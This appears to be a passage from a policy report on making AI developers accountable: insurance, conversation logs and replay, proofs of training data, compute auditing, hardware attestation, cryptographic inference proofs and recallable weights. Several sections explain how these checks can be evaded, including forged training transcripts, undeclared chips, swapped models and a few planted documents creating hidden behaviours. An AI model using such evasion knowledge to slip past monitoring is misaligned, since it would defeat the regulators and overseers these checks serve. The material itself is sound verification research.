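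Insurance could cover part of the gap, and insurers might require precautions as a condition, but some are withdrawing coverage instead. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) describes standard policy wording, introduced from January 2026, that excludes harm from generative AI, and an absolute exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley. Bauer's model covers contracts for expert services, not injuries. Under its assumed values, the provider's funds limit what it can credibly promise in three of 24 situations without the exclusions and in 11 with them.

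Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one faulty update can affect every customer of a model at once. They can cover house fires because most houses don't burn on the same day. Spreading policies across developers may not help enough, because different models can make the same mistakes. Bauer cites research on more than 350 language models which found that, in one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

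Nuclear power has a similar problem, and many countries require reactor operators to carry insurance up to a fixed amount, sometimes backed by public money. The EU Directive leaves nuclear accidents to the international conventions that set such rules. Compulsory insurance for frontier developers would make more money available to victims and put a price on some risks. It wouldn't cover a disaster that killed millions of people, and no payment could compensate for one. Governments need to prevent such disasters, even if liability works well for ordinary injuries.

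### Evidence that lasts until the trial

The simplest improvement is to keep a complete log as the conversation happens. It should include the conversation, the exact model version, the hidden instructions, any memories of earlier chats, the filters' warnings and the random numbers used to choose each word. Without the filters' warnings, a court can't tell whether the developer missed the danger or noticed it and did nothing.

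Keeping everyone's chats for years would be a serious intrusion on privacy. In a 2025 copyright case, OpenAI fought a court order that required it to preserve conversations users had deleted. A developer could give each user a signed receipt containing the model version and a hash of the conversation. The user would keep the text, and a court could later confirm that nobody had altered it. Families might not be able to open a dead relative's files, so they would also need a way to request access. A regulator could test the system by staging 1,000 conversations and asking for the record of each one three years later. The EU Directive normally gives people three years to sue after they learn of the damage and who is liable. At least 990 complete and unaltered records would be a good result.

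Experts also need the old weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. Reproducing a model's answers exactly is harder than saving its weights. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, found in 2025 that a model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even with random word choice switched off, because servers process requests in groups of varying size, which slightly changes the arithmetic. After the engineers rewrote the calculations, all 1,000 answers matched. A preserved version would be fit for use in court if an independent laboratory could reproduce 99% of a sample of logged answers word for word.

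Replay makes it possible to test what caused an output. An expert can run the conversation up to the harmful answer 1,000 times, then repeat this with one feature removed. Suppose that the model gives a harmful answer in 300 runs with its memory on and in 60 with it off. On the same reasoning as before, the memory feature accounts for

(300 − 60) / 300 = 80%

of the harmful answers. This says nothing about whether the answer caused the injury, which no one can replay. If the chance of that is 60%, the chance that the memory feature led to the injury through this answer is only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Long conversations add another difficulty, because a different answer early on would have changed what the person wrote next.

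Experts will probably want another AI model to grade thousands of replays. Bauer cites research in which such graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so people would have to check a sample of the grades. Courts could start relying on these tests if experts for opposing sides, working separately on 50 logged conversations, usually estimated a feature's share within ten percentage points of each other.

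The hosting sites' fingerprints can help show which open model an altered copy came from. A court also needs to know which change made the copy dangerous and who made it. If all the earlier versions survive, an expert can give each the same prompts and look for the step where harmful answers become common. Researchers could test this method on 100 models, each with four successive authors, only one of whom introduced a harmful behaviour. The method would be useful if they found the right step in at least 90 models and the hosting site could then name the person responsible. That person may still be unable to pay, so victims would also need the compensation schemes that the EU Directive lets governments set up for such cases.

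## Proving what was trained and what is running

Regulators mostly have to rely on developers' claims about how much compute they used, what data they trained on and which model answered a customer. Researchers have proposed ways to check these claims without making developers publish their weights or data. Developers may want these tools too. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, predicts strong demand if developers or countries agree to slow down together, because each would need credible evidence that the others had slowed down.

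### Snapshots, transcripts and re-runs

An early design came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It covers specialised data-centre chips and leaves personal computers alone. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and records a hash of that copy.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in the order of use, the settings, and checkpoints, meaning full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
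3. An inspector picks some of the developer's chips at random, reads their hashes and asks for the transcript that explains them.
4. The inspector picks random segments of the transcript, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results.

Random checks make this affordable. If 1% of the segments are false and a re-run always exposes a false one, the chance that 300 checks catch at least one is

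1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If a training run is divided into 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them would take 3% of the original compute. The developer has to commit to the transcript before it learns which segments the inspector will choose. A developer that falsified only one of the 10,000 segments would still have a 97% chance of escaping detection.

A developer might also leave some chips out of the transcript, so inspectors would need a register of who owns which chips. Suppose a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Shavit estimates that inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Watching ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of that size would take about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

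The firmware in Shavit's design can't reliably tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. Shavit also had no proven way to detect a forged transcript.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the problem of forged transcripts. In its protocol, the developer hashes every document and computes a random seed from all the hashes. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one document changes the whole order, so a developer can't train on one dataset and afterwards construct a more innocent one that leads to the same weights.

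The inspector then uses the fact that a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

If the transcript is accurate, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the segment containing the document, then slowly declines. This test compares the model just before and just after it trained on the document, whereas membership inference looks for a faint trace of the document in the finished weights. The inspector can test 1% of the documents in every segment and re-run only the segments that look suspicious.

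These tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting re-runs. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion. The tests detected transcripts that joined two separate runs, contained invented checkpoints or listed data the model had not used. Re-running a segment of training also revealed when the developer had secretly added 5% computer code to its data. The memorisation signal grew stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

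The protocol can't detect small additions to the training data, such as one copyrighted book or the 250 planted documents that are enough to create a hidden behaviour. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash data that the model hasn't generated yet. That gap matters more now than in 2023, since reinforcement learning is a growing part of training for developers' best models. The developer also has to trust the inspector with its data, weights and code.

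Later researchers have tried to remove that last requirement with zero-knowledge proofs, which would keep the data and weights secret. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer commits to its data and starting weights, then proves that each update used permitted data and followed the stated procedure. The method covers fine-tuning of a small set of weights. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to a dataset authenticated by an authority, such as a hospital, without proving each update.

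*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. A proof for a sample of 512 tokens takes between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds, depending on model size. The developer must also compute a commitment to the weights, which takes about half an hour for the largest model. At 130.6 seconds per sample, covering a trillion training tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware, so this method too depends on random checks.

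Many people want proof that a developer did not train on their work, and Reuel and colleagues list this as a separate open problem. A proof covering every training step, from the random starting weights to the finished model, would rule out the use of any other data. Random checks can only rule out large additions. Inspectors could test their method on 50 training runs of models with at least 10 billion weights, where half the runs include 1% undisclosed data spread throughout. A law could rely on the method if inspectors caught 95% of the dishonest runs, accused no honest developer and used at most 5% of the training compute.

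### Checking reported compute

A verified transcript also settles how much compute a run took, since it contains the size of the model and the number of tokens. Until such transcripts exist, regulators can compare a developer's figure with other records. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

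At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 45 megawatts for three months, which would be obvious from electricity bills.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud billing records and electricity metering as usable now, but neither shows whether a company trained one large model or two smaller ones. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip data when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Purpose-built meters would take leading chip firms an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

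Finding undeclared chips is the hardest part of verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, a data centre of that size could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about a month.

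For declared data centres, reported compute is therefore "weakened" but still checkable. Auditors could estimate the compute used in 20 past runs from bills, meters and chip registers, without seeing the developers' figures. If their estimates came within 20% of the verified totals for 19 of the 20 runs, the AI Office would have a sound basis for challenging a reported figure that fell well short of an auditor's estimate.

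### Attestation of the model being served

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software or model it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When a server starts, the hardware verifies its firmware and hashes the other software as it loads. That software then hashes the model's weights. A customer or regulator sends the server a random number, and the server returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report. If the hash of the weights matches the one an auditor recorded, the server has loaded the audited file.

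*Attestable Audit* (2026) shows how this can work when the weights are secret. The server's software is open source, so anyone can check that it hashes the weights it loads. A certificate links that hash to the audit's results, such as a score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in a document, so a customer can confirm the score without seeing the weights.

An attestation report containing a hash of the running model would fix much of what weakens audits of hosted models, because replacing the model would change the hash and show that the audit no longer applied. The report also has to cover the hidden instructions, filters and settings, which can change a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. It protects only people whose software checks it, since a provider could still send everyone else to an unattested server.

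Users have to trust the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware, as well as the server's code. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation just moves trust from the provider to the chip vendor. This still helps a regulator that suspects the provider and has no reason to suspect the vendor, but it is less helpful to a government that distrusts both.

Attestation slows a model only slightly. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested models up to Llama 3.1 70B on an H100 and measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most queries. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two smaller models, also on one chip. A frontier model needs many chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April that the protected mode didn't yet support more than one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes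 a newer generation that also encrypts the links between chips and, after tuning, runs "almost on par" with unprotected chips. Attesting a training run on thousands of chips is still a research problem.

Companies already sell attested inference. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft Azure publishes a policy for one such service that lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its hidden instructions. To test such a service, a provider could secretly change one of these three components in half of 2,000 sessions. If regulators posing as customers detected at least 999 of the 1,000 changes with no false alarms, an audit of a hosted model would "hold" against substitution.

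### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

A cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from particular weights without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. It then attaches a proof to an answer, and anyone with the commitment can check that proof. They have to trust only the cryptography and the checking program.

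Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a provider says that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. A checker can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, while the check takes about 6 × 10^8. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near 2^31, the probability that a wrong C passes is at most about one in two billion. Modern proof systems extend this idea to every step of a language model, and some also mask the values so that the checker learns nothing about the weights from the proof.

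In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system of this kind. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that it has produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token. One H100 handles about 111 tokens a second, and each proof is about 19 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times normal running. By default, a proof covers only one token. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly.

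Solberg's own system, Sable, proves an entire reply, including the random choice of words. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Both systems are a big advance on the 2024 system zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of the much smaller Llama 2 7B in a test reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

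Proving ten million replies a day at 6.4 cents each would cost $640,000, but a regulator doesn't need to check them all. If the provider commits to every reply and the regulator then chooses 300 a day at random, the proofs cost about $19 a day and have a 95% chance of exposing a provider that used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more, but the overhead is no longer a strong objection to spot checks.

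Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Proof systems like FlashProve and Sable work with whole numbers, so their proofs cover a converted version of a model that normally uses decimal fractions. Solberg found that the converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve the converted version for the proof to cover the model customers used.

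Song's alternative checks random parts of the calculation as the provider actually ran it, allowing for rounding errors. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. So far Song has tested the method on fairly small models.

Output proofs would be ready for regulatory use if a developer served a frontier model in provable form for a month, with test scores within one percentage point of the ordinary version's, and if independent attackers couldn't get any false reply accepted.

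### Weights that need renewed permission

Attestation could also let a developer recall a model that customers run on their own machines. The developer would distribute only encrypted weights. To run the model, a customer's server would send the developer an attestation report showing that it uses approved chips and software. The developer would reply with a key that only those chips can use and a permission valid for, say, 30 days. The chips would decrypt the weights in protected memory. Unless the developer renewed the permission, they would delete the key when it expired.

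A regulator could then order the developer to stop renewing customers' permissions. If these expired evenly over the month, half the copies would stop within 15 days and the rest by day 30. Copying these models would no longer defeat a recall, because a copied file is useless without a key. The recall would still be "weakened", since anyone who extracted the decrypted weights could share them as an ordinary file.

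None of this affects weights that are already public, such as those of DeepSeek's R1 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which aren't encrypted and run on chips that require no authorization. Locking weights would also remove much of what people value in open ones, such as outside research and access that nobody can cut off.

Other proposals put the lock on the chip instead of the file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small circuits each control an essential part of a chip and need regular permission to keep working. Each circuit has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. In another proposal, a chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. A chip lock would stop all work on the chip, including harmless work, and would not affect the millions of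 chips already sold.

Developers could test locked weights by giving a harmless model to 1,000 customers and then withdrawing permission to run it. The Commission could treat the lock as a working recall if at least 999 copies stopped on time and several well-funded teams failed to extract the weights in a year of trying.

### Rounding, secrets and off-switches

Re-running a training segment rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round after each operation, so the order of the operations matters. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and over many steps two honest runs drift apart. Inspectors therefore accept a re-run if

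distance between the two results / average distance moved in the segment < ε

Honest developers can fail verification if the tolerance ε is too small, and dishonest ones can hide changes if it is too large. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't detect some very small changes to the weights that could create a hidden behaviour. Attestation doesn't need a tolerance because it compares hashes of a stored file, which can be copied exactly.

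Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its security features, as Shavit acknowledges, so inspectors would also have to check chips for tampering.

Confidentiality is hardest to protect when inspectors re-run training. Shavit proposes a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would supply its data and weights only inside the cluster, and the inspector would learn whether they passed. Rival governments may not find any processor they both trust, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) studies how to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without such a processor. Song points out that even a zero-knowledge system can leak information about the hidden computation if an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof, because the failures form a revealing pattern.

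Renewable permission also concentrates power. The US Commerce Department needed Anthropic's cooperation to shut off Fable 5. A government that held the keys to chip licences could shut down a foreign country's data centres directly, and many states would refuse to buy chips on those terms. Some proposals would require several governments to agree, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that nobody has worked out the details, including what happens when a government doesn't respond. If silence counts as refusing renewal, one government can stop everyone's chips by doing nothing. If it counts as consent to renewal, governments that agree on an urgent shutdown may need the others to actively vote for it.

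The most basic objection is that proving which model ran does not show whether the model is safe. A model with a hidden behaviour can be hashed like any other, and every proof that it produced an answer can be valid. Attestation makes a good audit more useful, but it also makes a bad one look more credible. If auditors missed a dangerous ability, customers will get cryptographic confirmation that they are using the model the auditors wrongly cleared.

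### What exists at the end of 2026

Surveys published this year differ mostly on how close each verification mechanism is to use. They disagree less about which mechanisms would be useful than earlier debates might suggest. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) alone lists 28 mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Stage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records and electricity meters | Deployed | Can't reliably identify disguised training |
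| Inspectors in data centres | Usable now | Labour; no continuous view |
| Attested serving of a model | Deployed commercially | Trust in the chip vendor |
| Location checks on chips | Feasible with existing technology | Not yet in use for export controls |
| Proof of a model's output | Prototype, up to 400.7 billion parameters | Covers a converted model |
| Proof of training data | Prototype, up to 13 billion parameters | Small additions; reinforcement learning |
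| Tamper-resistant compute meters | On paper | No working prototype |
| Renewable chip licences and off-switches | On paper | Security; control of the keys |
| Joint approval by several governments before a run | On paper | No prototype or agreed rules |

The location check, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends, measures how quickly a chip responds to trusted servers. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is near the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that setting up and running such a system for several years would cost less than $1 million.

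Most of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared don't depend entirely on the speculative mechanisms. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training, and four include off-switches. An agreement could therefore start with inspectors in data centres and add the cryptography as it matures. Domestic regulators could start sooner by requiring attestation for audited models, since the hardware is already on sale.
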